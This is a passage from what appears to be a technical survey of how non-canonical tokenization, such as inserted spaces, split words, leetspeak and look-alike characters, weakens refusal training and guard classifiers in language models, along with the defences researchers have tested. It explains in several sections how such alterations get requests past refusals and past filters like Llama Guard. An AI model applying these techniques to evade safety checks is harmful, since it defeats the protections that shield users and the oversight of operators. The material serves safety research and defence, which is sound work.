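Inserting spaces made the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the requests where it had been positive, depending on the model. But Li and colleagues chose the positions of the spaces to lower the gap, so these figures don't show how often accidental spaces would make it negative. In Qwen3-4B, spaces in chosen positions made the gap negative in 86% of cases, and spaces in random positions did so in 29%.

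Changing the tokens does not always move the gap much. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-letter changes across four models. Every change altered the token sequence, but only 13% to 25%, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than one point. In Qwen3-4B, unusual characters that added tokens without splitting words moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces.

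In all six models tested, including one with 72 billion parameters, changing a word that made the request dangerous prevented refusals 16 to 28 percentage points more often than changing a neutral word. But this measure counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a non-refusal. When a judge counted only harmful answers, changing the dangerous word had the larger effect in just four of the six models. Changing that word may remove the reason to refuse but also hide what the user wants.

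These results suggest that refusal depends on recognising particular words, not only on whether the text looks familiar. But they don't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the wrong or extra characters.

### From the first token to a harmful answer

A negative gap doesn't show what the rest of the answer contains. Li and colleagues had a language model judge the 167 answers that four models gave after the gap became negative. The last column comes from the gap's validation test, which didn't include Gemma, and shows how often each model complied with unaltered requests.

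| Model | Answers judged | Harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful | Complied with unaltered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 | not tested |
| Total | 167 | 30 | 50 | 87 | |

Li and colleagues report that 48% of these answers were harmful, including 30% that were only partly harmful and came with significant caveats. The other 18% fully provided what the request asked for.

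The study also doesn't directly compare these answers with answers to the same requests in their original form. The compliance rates in the last column are a rough substitute, although complying is not quite the same as giving a harmful answer. After a flip, 56% of Llama's answers were at least partly harmful, whereas it complied with only 12% of unaltered requests. For Qwen3 the figures are 29% and 26%, so there is little evidence that the spaces made its behaviour worse. For Mistral they are 65% and 48%, a much smaller gap than Llama's. Most of the evidence for lost refusals in this test therefore comes from Llama.

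The judge's labels are another source of error. Li and colleagues had three language models label the same 50 answers from a retrained version of Llama, and the three judges labeled 24%, 32% and 42% of the answers as at least partly harmful. Across four versions of Llama, all three judges gave the same label to only 127 of 180 answers. The main judge saw just the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could miss harmful details further on. No humans checked the labels.

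### How much the models understand

The label "not harmful" covers both refusals and answers to a different question, so it doesn't show whether a model understood the request and declined it or misread it. To test understanding separately, Li and colleagues asked five models what 20 broken-up words referred to. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama 45%, Mistral 40%, Qwen3 35% and Gemma 30%.

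Llama did far better at repeating correctly spelled words split into single-letter tokens, although that was a different task. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 20 words, and there was no test with intact words for comparison. A full request gives more context than a single word, so the models may understand requests better than these scores suggest.

Among the four models with judged answers, Llama and Mistral recovered more words than the other two and also gave more harmful answers. This fits the idea that a model has to understand a request before it can give a harmful answer, though four models are too few to establish a link.

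*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) is a stronger challenge to the idea that models usually understand what they fail to refuse. It classifies 10,500 responses that five open models gave to harmful requests in seven altered forms, and counts failures to understand separately from safe handling. Leetspeak, encoded text and combinations of changes cut harmful answers almost to zero but sharply increased failures to understand. Emoji and invisible characters left most requests understandable, and their effect on harmful answers varied between models.

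This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that leetspeak can also collapse the refusal gap. But a model may fail to begin with a refusal because it no longer understands the request, so the gap can collapse without any harmful answer following. Li and colleagues also selected many of their changes for their effect on the model, which favours the rare cases where a request remains readable but no longer triggers a refusal. It therefore seems that a model can understand a damaged request without refusing it, but that this is not the typical result.

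*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) comes closer to measuring both abilities on the same prompts, testing whether models can decode altered harmful and harmless requests and whether they refuse them. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and alteration, decoding rates for the two kinds of request differed by at most 2 percentage points. However, half of the 16 seem to involve alterations that none of the models could read, so the rates would be near zero for both kinds. In the remaining case, where letters were replaced with look-alikes, Tülu-3-8B decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. Its refusal rates differed by 46 points, which the difference in decoding could hardly explain.

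That result counts against the simplest version of the argument, that altered text escapes safety training altogether, because Tülu's behaviour still depended on whether the request was harmful. The unreadable alterations produced refusal rates near 100% for both harmful and harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests would therefore have made the models look very safe, even though they hadn't understood the requests.

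### Where the refusal signal appears

The residual stream is a sum, so one can estimate how much each layer adds to the refusal gap. Write u_l for what layer *l* adds at the last position of the prompt, and d for the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score the best refusing token and the best complying one. Then

refusal gap ≈ Σ (u_l · d), over all layers *l*.

Li and colleagues recovered 65% to 87% of the gap this way. In all five models, most layers pushed towards complying, but a smaller group of late layers had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The last layer of Qwen3-4B alone added 53 points.

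The paper places the signal in roughly the last 30% of layers. That figure is loose for Llama, whose group runs from layer 20 to 31 of 32 (counting from zero), or the last 38%. A second list in the paper starts at layer 16, which makes it the last half.

A late layer can raise the score of "Sorry" even if earlier layers have already determined that the model will refuse. Late layers prepare whatever token comes next, so the same pattern might appear when the model selects between two city names. Repeating the calculation with harmless pairs of words would show whether any part of this pattern is specific to refusal.

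Li and colleagues also used activation patching, which can test causes more directly. They describe copying the vector at the last position from a run with the intact request into a run with the altered one. In the first layers, this vector contains little about the request, so copying it should change almost nothing. After the last layer, copying it must close the whole gap between the two runs, because the model computes the first token from that vector alone.

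The published figures show the opposite pattern. For Llama, patching restored about 100% of the gap in the first 12 layers and less than 4% in layers 25 to 28. That pattern would make sense if the researchers had instead patched the tokens of the request, or had copied vectors from the altered run into the intact one. In both cases, the steepest change would occur at the layers where information about the request reaches the last position. For Llama and Mistral, that happens at roughly layers 13 to 20, before the late layers write most of the refusal signal.

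### Why rebuilding the word may not be enough

Busigin and Pinter found that similar models assemble most split words within about six layers. To refuse, the model must still recognise that the request is harmful, carry this information to the position where the answer begins, and raise the score of a token that starts a refusal there.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are distinct steps. The researchers compared internal vectors at the last token of the request with those at the end of the chat markers that follow it. The vectors at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the markers grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. When the researchers left out the markers, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96.0%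 to 58.9%, and those of two other models fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

They then computed a direction for harmfulness at the first position and one for refusal at the second, each as the difference between two group averages. To tell the two apart, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although that direction makes the model refuse when given the request directly.

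A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered had vectors closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same for some successful attacks, but not for persuasion, which sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless. None of the attacks they studied split words, so it is unknown which of the two patterns requests with split words follow.

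A rebuilt word could fail to bring back the refusal in at least three ways. The simplest is that the model rebuilds the word only approximately. The refusal gap is the difference between large opposing contributions, so a modest loss on one side can reverse it. Suppose some layers add 60 points towards refusing and the others add 45 towards complying, for a gap of 15. If the split weakens the first group by a third and leaves the second unchanged, the gap becomes 40 − 45 = −5, even though the model may still have more than enough information to understand the word.

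Another possibility is that the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, because later training linked recognising harm to refusing only for ordinary text. This is the most specific version of the training-gap argument.

The third possibility is that the model recognizes the request too late. In one example from Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B began its answer by remarking on a possible typo. It had already started to help by the time it worked out the intended word, and it went on to discuss the dangerous substance the word named. If timing is the problem, a model that reasons before answering should refuse more often, and Qwen3-4B did. With reasoning switched on, it gave harmful answers to 3 of 200 altered requests (1.5%), down from 11 (5.5%). Nearly all its refusals followed reasoning that explicitly considered safety.

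Reasoning didn't help every model. When the models were instructed to analyse each request first, Mistral's refusal rate on 50 altered requests rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Even where refusals increased, timing may not have been the cause, because reasoning also restates the request in canonical tokens and gives the model another chance to consider safety.

No published study appears to have measured both how a model rebuilds words and its refusal signal on the same inputs. Busigin and Pinter studied words but not whether the model would refuse a request containing them. Li and colleagues measured the refusal gap but did not check inside the model whether it had rebuilt the words. A joint study could use canonicity for the first step, the comparison by Zhao and colleagues for the second, and the refusal gap for the third. For split requests where the gap collapsed,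 different results would point to different faults.

| Word rebuilt | Harm recognised | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the model doesn't understand the word |
| yes | no | it understands the word but doesn't recognise the harm |
| yes | yes | recognising the harm doesn't lead to a refusal |

Such a study would need the same requests in canonical tokens for comparison. It would also need harmless requests with similar splits, since an unusual split might change all three measures whatever the request is about. For technical terms that have no single-token form, the word-repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues could replace canonicity.

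## Content filters and checks on the input

Besides training models to refuse, many services run a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are public examples. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) distinguishes guards that check only the request from guards that also check the answer. Checking the answer should help with broken-up text, because instruct models usually reply in fluent, canonical text even to a fragmented request, while a guard that checks only the request has to classify the fragmented text.

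### Why a filter can misread what the model understands

A guard may use a different tokenizer from the model it protects. For example, the model's tokenizer might split the misspelling `_cta` into `[_c, t, a]`, while the guard's tokenizer, whose vocabulary includes `ta`, splits it into `[_c, ta]`. A misspelling that is easy for one of them to interpret may therefore be hard for the other. Tokenizers can also handle invisible characters differently, so *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing that the guard and the model treat them the same way.

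Guards also tend to be smaller than the models they protect, because they add to the cost of every request. Within a model family, smaller models usually lose more accuracy on unfamiliar tokens, so a small guard may fail on text that a larger model can still interpret. A guard's training, like refusal training, may have included only clean text.

Geh and colleagues found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that Llama Guard missed 3.3% of one set of harmful requests in ordinary tokens and 16.2% when the same text was split into non-canonical tokens. Llama Guard uses the same tokenizer as the Llama 3 model in that study, so a difference in tokenizers can't explain the increase. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but it already missed more than half of the requests in ordinary tokens, so its result is weak evidence of the split's effect.

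These figures apply only to guards that receive the unusual token numbers directly. A guard that receives text encodes it with its own tokenizer and gets the canonical form, whatever tokens the chat model receives. This follows from how tokenizers work.

Changes to the text itself do affect such a guard. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes "token segmentation bias", in which inserted characters split words and change a guard's verdict. Llama Guard was highly unstable when emoji split words. The paper's own detector, which uses the scores of particular tokens instead of a written verdict, remained stable.

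Llama Guard 3 did better in tests by Li and colleagues, where it flagged 95% of about 40,500 altered inputs. As a filter in front of Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one altered version from 37% to 10%, and in front of Mistral-7B from 35% to 7%. Refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.8 percentage points for each model, or two questions out of 250. A guard can add a lot of protection even if it sometimes misclassifies altered text, though a 5% miss rate per input matters more when someone can try many versions.

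### What each check can cover

Services can also check or clean the input before it reaches the guard and the model. The table shows which of the three situations from the first section each check can address. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, not test results.

| Check | Same text, unusual tokens | Misspelled text | Separators or look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only text | yes | no | no |
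| Retokenization | yes | no | no |
| Unicode normalization | no | no | some look-alikes and invisible characters |
| Spelling correction | no | partly | a few cases |
| Random re-splitting | changes the split but doesn't restore it | no | no |
| Characters per token | only if it counts the tokens received | only if errors are dense | only if changes are dense |

### Accepting only text, and retokenization

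If a service accepts only text, its own tokenizer splits that text, so users can't submit a different split. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing models, notes that hosted models typically work this way. This restriction prevents every unusual split of unchanged text, and it causes no false alarms because it doesn't classify anything.

Geh and colleagues object that some users need to send token numbers, for example for fine-tuning, and that the restriction does not protect open models. The second objection applies to every check in this section, since anyone running an open model can remove them.

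Retokenization lets a service keep accepting token numbers. It applies the round trip from the first section to whatever it receives:

R(t) = encode(decode(t)).

This turns `[_c, at]` into `[_cat]`. The service must then pass the new tokens to the model, because if it only checked them and passed on the old ones, the model would still receive `[_c, at]`. It must also join the text before encoding it, because encoding `_c` and `at` separately would recreate `[_c, at]`.

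A service could instead reject non-canonical token sequences, which *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls invalid, but it would also reject some harmless input. Models occasionally produce non-canonical sequences themselves, and an agent may send them back as part of its next prompt.

### Whether duplicate tokens reopen the gap

Geh and colleagues argue that retokenization completely solves the problem only if it loses no information, which isn't true of most tokenizers. For example, tokens 330 and 235317 in Gemma 2 both decode to the letter q. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same text in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

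Retokenization works because it loses information. The encoder sees only the decoded text, so if two token sequences t and u satisfy decode(t) = decode(u), then R(t) = R(u). If a user sends either of the two tokens for q, the model gets the one that the tokenizer normally chooses. Likewise, `[_cat]` and `[_c, at]` decode to the same text, so retokenization gives the same result for both. Non-canonical tokenizations exist only because different token sequences can decode to the same text.

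Retokenization preserves the user's text as long as decoding the tokenizer's output recovers it, which *What Language is This?* (2026) describes as typical. Losing the distinction raised in the objection therefore does not create a way around the check.

The number of pairs also exaggerates how much ordinary text is affected. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) found that SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer program, creates 128 tokens that all decode to the same character. One group of that size contains 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 pairs, equal to 97% of the number in Gemma 2. These tokens may represent bytes that have no meaning alone, which the software displays as the same placeholder. In a full text, such bytes combine into different characters. Neither paper makes this connection, which is an inference from the numbers.

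Retokenizing input can erase the distinction between a control token, such as the marker that opens a user's turn, and user text that spells the same marker. If a service decodes a whole conversation and encodes it again with markers enabled, the typed text may become a real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) studies this kind of forgery and reports that reserved tokens reached the model's input in 27.3% of cases without a defence. A service can avoid creating this problem by retokenizing only the user's text, with control tokens switched off, and adding the real markers afterwards.

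### Why retokenization doesn't help with altered text

Retokenization can't correct the misspelling `_cta` or the hyphenated `_c-a-t`, because both are already in canonical tokens and retokenization leaves every canonical sequence unchanged (R(t) = t). Recovering `_cat` requires changing the text, and any check that does this can also change text that was already correct.

### Unicode normalization

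Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows more than one way to write text that looks the same. Normalization converts these variants to a single form. *Stringalign* (2026) compares the four standard forms. One, NFC, combines an A and a separate ring into the single character Å. Another, NFKC, also replaces stylised characters, so a Gothic 𝔗 becomes a plain T.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so converting one to the other requires a separate table of look-alikes. The best measurements of such tables come from work on detectors of AI-written text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that look-alike letters fooled one detector 41% of the time, before and after NFKC normalization.

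*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied NFKC normalization. For text containing look-alikes, this restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its level on clean text. Invisible characters had made one detector label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1%.

Unicode's full list of confusable characters did worse than the short table. It reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but didn't restore detection. It also increased false positives on clean human text for four of the nine detectors. One likely reason is that the full list is meant for comparing strings, not cleaning them. For instance, it maps m to rn, which turns "modern" into "rnodern".

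Other steps can damage ordinary text too. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that removing every invisible character can break Indic scripts and emoji, which use some of them legitimately. The cleaning steps in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) include removing accents, which would turn German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). That paper also found that cleaning the text at the time of classification helped, but cleaning the training data removed altered examples that the detector could learn from.

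The same gains may carry over to guard models, but this is an inference, since detecting AI-written text is a different task. In a closer test, Li and colleagues measured how often normalizing a request restores a chat model's refusal. It did so in 60% to 100% of cases for leetspeak and 75% to 100% for unusual capitals, depending on the model. For spaces inside words, it restored no refusals in four of the five models and 33% in the fifth. The 33% and one of the zeros each come from at most three cases.

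Spaces are harder to handle because they also belong in ordinary text. A program can safely replace a Gothic letter wherever it appears, but it can't remove every space. *Attacking Only Half the Data* restored most detection by reducing each group of spaces to one, but that wouldn't help with a single space in the middle of a word. To fix that, a program would have to work out which neighbouring pieces belong together, which is closer to spelling correction.

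### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector replaces words that look wrong with similar words from a list. Placed before a guard, it could turn a misspelled request back into text that the guard can classify.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested spelling correction on maths and reading questions after swapping neighbouring letters in a tenth of the words. Their detector used each word's rarity, the probability a model gave it, and the number of tokens it took. The detector had an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, and the number of tokens alone scored 0.70 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are misspelled with the share of misspelled words that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

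Finding the words was easier than repairing them. The corrector restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. It didn't harm clean text, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy for any of the four models on either task. Giving the models the original tokens fully restored their accuracy, so the problem was the quality of the corrections.

A wrong correction can be worse than a typo because it produces a normal word with a different meaning. An ordinary spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong keystrokes on BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions, but lowered accuracy when letters were swapped. Having Llama-3.1-8B correct the text lowered its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Correctors also cannot detect a wrong digit, such as a 6 typed instead of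 a 9.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test correction in front of a safety filter, where the results could differ. A filter doesn't need exact numbers, and it may need only a few words to recognise a harmful request. But those words may be technical terms missing from the corrector's list, and the corrector could replace them with something harmless. It could also turn a harmless name into a dangerous word.

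Checking both the original and the corrected text, and flagging the request if either looks harmful, would reduce the first risk but not the second. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends a similar double check for Unicode, with an alert when normalization removes control or formatting characters.

### Random re-splitting

In 2023, Neel Jain and other researchers proposed a different defence, also called retokenization. It splits the text at random instead of restoring the canonical tokens. The aim was to disrupt attacks that depend on one exact sequence of tokens.

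*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* uses BPE-dropout, skipping each merge with a probability of 0.2. In the toy vocabulary, `_cat` takes three merges, so it stays whole with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%, if each merge is tried only once.

The defence is counterproductive as a remedy for unusual splits, because it gives the model such splits even when the user typed ordinary text. This is an inference from later work on non-canonical tokens.

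SmoothLLM, a related defence, changes random characters in several copies of a request and follows the majority of the model's answers. Li and colleagues tested it with ten copies, swapping a tenth of the characters. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.6% of the requests that it had refused in their original form. The share was 15% when requests that it hadn't refused in their original form were included, which the defence doesn't affect.

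The random changes can themselves make a model less likely to refuse. In a separate test on 50 harmful requests, Llama refused most of the ten changed copies for 88% of the requests, but Qwen-2.5-7B did so for only 50%.

### Counting characters per token

Tokenizers give common words long tokens and unfamiliar strings short ones, so the average token length shows how unusual a text is. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flag the prompt if the result falls below a threshold. In one example with GPT-4o's tokenizer, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage with each letter moved three places along the alphabet takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.92.

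The check adds almost no computation because the service has to tokenize the text anyway. An older alternative, perplexity filtering, runs a language model to measure how unlikely the text is. Zychlinski and Kainan tested three small models and found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones.

One test of the token count used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, such as reversed text, leetspeak and binary code. Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9% for the four tokenizers tested.

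They don't report false alarms separately, but their figures allow an estimate. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.4% for each of four encodings. The simplest explanation is that the check caught nearly every encoded prompt and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. Since half the prompts in each comparison were ordinary, an error rate of 0.6% would mean false alarms on 1.2% of the ordinary ones. The same reasoning gives 0.8% for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o and 0.4% for Llama 3.2.

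Those rates are low, but encoded prompts may be rare. Suppose a service gets a million ordinary requests a day and 100 encoded ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the check would flag 8,000 ordinary requests, and about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

The high accuracy also applies only to prompts that are encoded from beginning to end. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test typos, unusual splits or a few spaces inside a word. In their English example, the count would have to rise from 128 to 210 tokens before the average fell below the threshold, but breaking up one important word adds only a few tokens. A check that tokenizes the text itself also can't detect an unusual split of unchanged text, because it counts the canonical tokens.

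They suggest applying the threshold to a moving window of, for example, five tokens to find short encoded parts inside a normal prompt. They illustrate this with one text but report no error rates. False alarms would probably be much more common, because ordinary English has runs of short words. For example, "I do it if I" has 12 characters and probably five tokens, an average of 2.4 characters per token, which is below the threshold for all four tokenizers.

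### Ordinary text that looks broken

Any check that flags text for splitting into short tokens will also affect people whose normal writing splits that way. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Bengali, Tamil and Telugu nearly into single characters, so a check that flags text below 2.69 characters per token would flag almost everything written in those languages.

Zychlinski and Kainan saw this problem with Chinese and Arabic. To solve it, they also run GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often splits a character in these scripts into several bytes. Decoding each token separately then produces more characters than the original text has, which identifies the script. The service can exempt such text from the threshold, but altered text in these languages then passes unchecked too. A language written in plain Latin letters gets no exemption, even if the tokenizer splits it more finely than English.

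Code is another likely source of false alarms. The expression `x=a[i]+1` has eight characters and probably at least five tokens, which puts it well below the threshold. A spelling corrector could do more damage, since changing a variable's name in one place may stop a program from working. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test code, so it's unknown how often either problem would occur.

People who make many typing errors, including some with dyslexia and some writing in a second language, are more likely to be wrongly flagged when the check uses a short window. If every tenth word in the English example had a typo that added two tokens, the whole passage would still average about 4 characters per token and pass, but a five-token window would flag many of those typos. Making the check less sensitive to typos also makes it less likely to detect a single broken-up word in a harmful request, because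 typos and broken-up words can produce the same kinds of tokens.

A service could limit the harm by sending flagged text to a larger guard model instead of blocking it. A false alarm would then only delay the user briefly, if the larger guard can read the text. The early-layer probe for damaged questions could trigger the same check, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors and missed most failures when it flagged only a tenth of prompts.

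## Training on varied splits, and models that read bytes

Besides checking the input, developers can train the model on the same text split in many different ways, so that fewer splits are unfamiliar to it.

### From one split per word to many

The idea comes from machine translation. In 2018 Taku Kudo proposed subword regularization, which draws a new random split of each sentence every time the system trains on it. In place of the usual score for a correct translation, training maximises an average over splits:

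Σ E[ log P(y | x) ], over all sentence pairs,

where *x* is a random split of the source sentence and *y* a random split of its translation. Ordinary training uses the same formula with both splits fixed. The system sees each word in several forms and has a reason to learn how its pieces relate.

Kudo's method needed its own tokenizer, with a separate model to score the pieces. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, showed that ordinary BPE can also produce varied splits. Their version starts from single characters and repeats three steps:

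1. List every merge that the current pieces allow.
2. Cross out each one with probability p.
3. Apply the earliest-learned merge that is left, or stop if none is left.

With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays in single characters.

In the toy vocabulary, the four characters of `_cat` allow two merges, `a` + `t` and `_` + `c`. With p = 0.1, the tokenizer drops the first and keeps the second 9% of the time, which gives `[_c, a, t]`. Only `a` + `t` is then possible. If the tokenizer drops it again, it stops, so this route ends at `[_c, a, t]` with probability 0.9%. Otherwise it makes `at` and may still reach `[_cat]`. Following every route gives the probability of each possible split.

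| Split | Probability | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[_cat]` | (1−p)³(1+p) | 80.2% | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| `[_c, at]` | p(1−p)²(1+p) | 8.9% | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| `[_, cat]` | p(1−p)² | 8.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| `[_c, a, t]` | p²(1−p) | 0.9% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| `[_, c, at]` | p²(1−p) | 0.9% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| `[_, c, a, t]` | p² | 1.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

A skipped merge can be tried again in the next round, so the word stays whole more often than the 72.9% expected if each of its three merges were tried only once.

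No value of p makes the six splits equally likely, because p² is always larger than p²(1−p). At low p the model sees mostly the canonical form, and at high p mostly single characters. The amount of splitting is also hard to control. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout 50,000 times to one 15-word sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer. The average number of extra cuts was 0.75 at p = 0.1, 3 at p = 0.25 and 22 at p = 0.5.

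For translation, Provilkov and colleagues used p = 0.1 for most languages during training and ordinary BPE afterwards. BPE-dropout beat ordinary BPE on all 12 translation tasks, by about 0.5 to 2.4 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. It also beat Kudo's method on eight tasks and lost on one. Systems trained with high values of p could not translate ordinary text because it differed too much from their training data.

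The gains shrank as the training data grew. With 16 million sentence pairs, varying the splits in only the source text raised the score from 34.4 to 34.8, while varying them in the translations too lowered it to 33.7.

### Pretraining a language model on varied splits

The same distinction matters for language models, because pretraining teaches a model to predict every token it reads. Steger and colleagues tested varied splits in pretraining, in fine-tuning, and in the examples given in a prompt. They compared four ways of drawing the splits:

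- StochasTok, from earlier work by Sims and other researchers, picks a random token, cuts it in two, and repeats.
- StochasTok-Uni draws the number of cuts per token in the same way, then chooses evenly among all the ways of making them.
- Uniform-K chooses evenly among all splits of the whole text at a given edit distance, so it can also move the boundaries between canonical tokens.
- Uniform chooses evenly among all splits of the text.

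StochasTok favours some splits over others. In the toy vocabulary, `_cat` can become `[_c, at]` or `[_, cat]` with equal probability. A second cut can reach `[_, c, at]` from either, but `[_c, a, t]` only from `[_c, at]`, so `[_, c, at]` comes up twice as often.

For the pretraining test, Steger and colleagues trained versions of a very small model, with 50 million parameters, on web text. One was trained on canonical tokens and another on StochasTok splits with an average of half a cut per token. The table gives their perplexity on unseen text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

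| Pretraining | Canonical text | 0.1 cuts per token | 0.5 cuts per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.8 | 98.1 | 474.7 |
| 0.5 cuts per token | 53.1 | 43.9 | 30.3 |

The figures are comparable only within a column, since a finer split contains more tokens and many of them are easy to guess.

Varied pretraining helps greatly on split text but raises perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1. Much of that rise may not mean that the model learned the language less well. At an average of half a cut per token, StochasTok splits about a third of the tokens, by Steger and colleagues' formula. A model that had learned the language equally well would therefore give the intact token only about two thirds of its former probability and give the rest to the first pieces of other splits. That alone would raise perplexity to about 45.

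The model also lost some accuracy on canonical tokens. Its ARC-Easy score fell from 37.8 to 33.0 with canonical tokens, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, but rose from 27.2 to 31.2 on split text. On BLiMP, a grammar test, it lost 1.8 points with canonical tokens and gained 11.4 with split ones.

Training on varied splits may also help with real typing errors. On questions with keyboard mistakes, given to the model in canonical tokens, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5%. That is probably a gain of only five questions, since the percentages match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41. The same model's accuracy fell by 17 points on questions with contractions, and its average over the whole set of tests fell slightly.

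### Fine-tuning on varied splits

Fine-tuning avoids part of the cost because developers can split the question and keep the answer canonical. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in a given letter or is the shortest. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the result is

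W + s · B · A,

where *s* is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million values, while a correction of rank 16 has 131,072, or less than 1% as many. Steger and colleagues used rank 8.

The table shows accuracy on questions with canonical splits and the change, in percentage points, when the same questions were split at random, with every possible split equally likely.

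| Splits in fine-tuning | Cuts per token | Canonical accuracy | Change on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

The accuracy of the model trained only on canonical tokens fell from 94.0% to 64.2%. Training with an average of half a cut per token removed nearly all of that loss without lowering ordinary accuracy. This training also doesn't make the model slower to use, because ordinary users' text still reaches it as canonical tokens.

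The 29.8-point loss is not typical of language models, because this model is small and the puzzles ask about the letters and lengths of words, where tokens matter more than usual. The test of the remedy was also easy, because the model had practised on the same types of question and the training puzzles used only 1,000 common words. It may have learned how those words look when split, without becoming much better at reading other broken-up text.

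A harder test used splits that a search program chose to make the model answer wrongly. These splits cut accuracy from 94% to 6.1% for the model fine-tuned on canonical splits, but only to 69.6% for the one fine-tuned with Uniform-K. Training on varied splits therefore helps in the worst case too, although accuracy still drops a lot.

Steger and colleagues credit the more even sampling for part of the improvement, but one of their own experiments suggests that training on a wider range of splits matters more. They widened the range of splits StochasTok could produce without making the sampling even, and separately made the sampling even without widening the range. The wider range improved robustness when the search was allowed to go further, while sampling evenly over the old range made no significant difference.

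They also give a theoretical argument, deriving a limit on how far the output of a simplified one-layer model can move when *k* tokens change. The limit grows with √k. The proof assumes that each change replaces one token with another at the same position, but splitting a token adds one and shifts every later one, so far more than *k* positions can differ. The limit also applies however the model was trained. The case for training on varied splits therefore depends on the experiments.

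### Varied splits in the prompt

The least demanding option is to put split examples in the prompt, which changes no weights. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten solved examples before each question, either in canonical tokens or in StochasTok splits. On the word puzzles, randomly splitting the questions lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with canonical examples, but by only 5.9 with split ones. Split examples also raised accuracy on canonical questions from 83.9% to 87.7%, perhaps because they expose more of the spelling.

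On six general tests, the average loss shrank only from 5.6 points to 3.8. More surprisingly, under deliberately chosen worst-case splits, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 18.8% with five canonical examples to 50.4% with five split examples. Five examples can hardly teach a model to read new pieces, so the model probably had the ability already and the examples helped the model use it.

### English training and other languages

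Ghosh and Jyothi tried the remedy on general questions in many languages. They trained a model on 1,116 English science questions, using LoRA of rank 16, then tested it on the multilingual version of the benchmark those questions came from. They don't name the model in this experiment, but its scores before training match those of Qwen3-8B.

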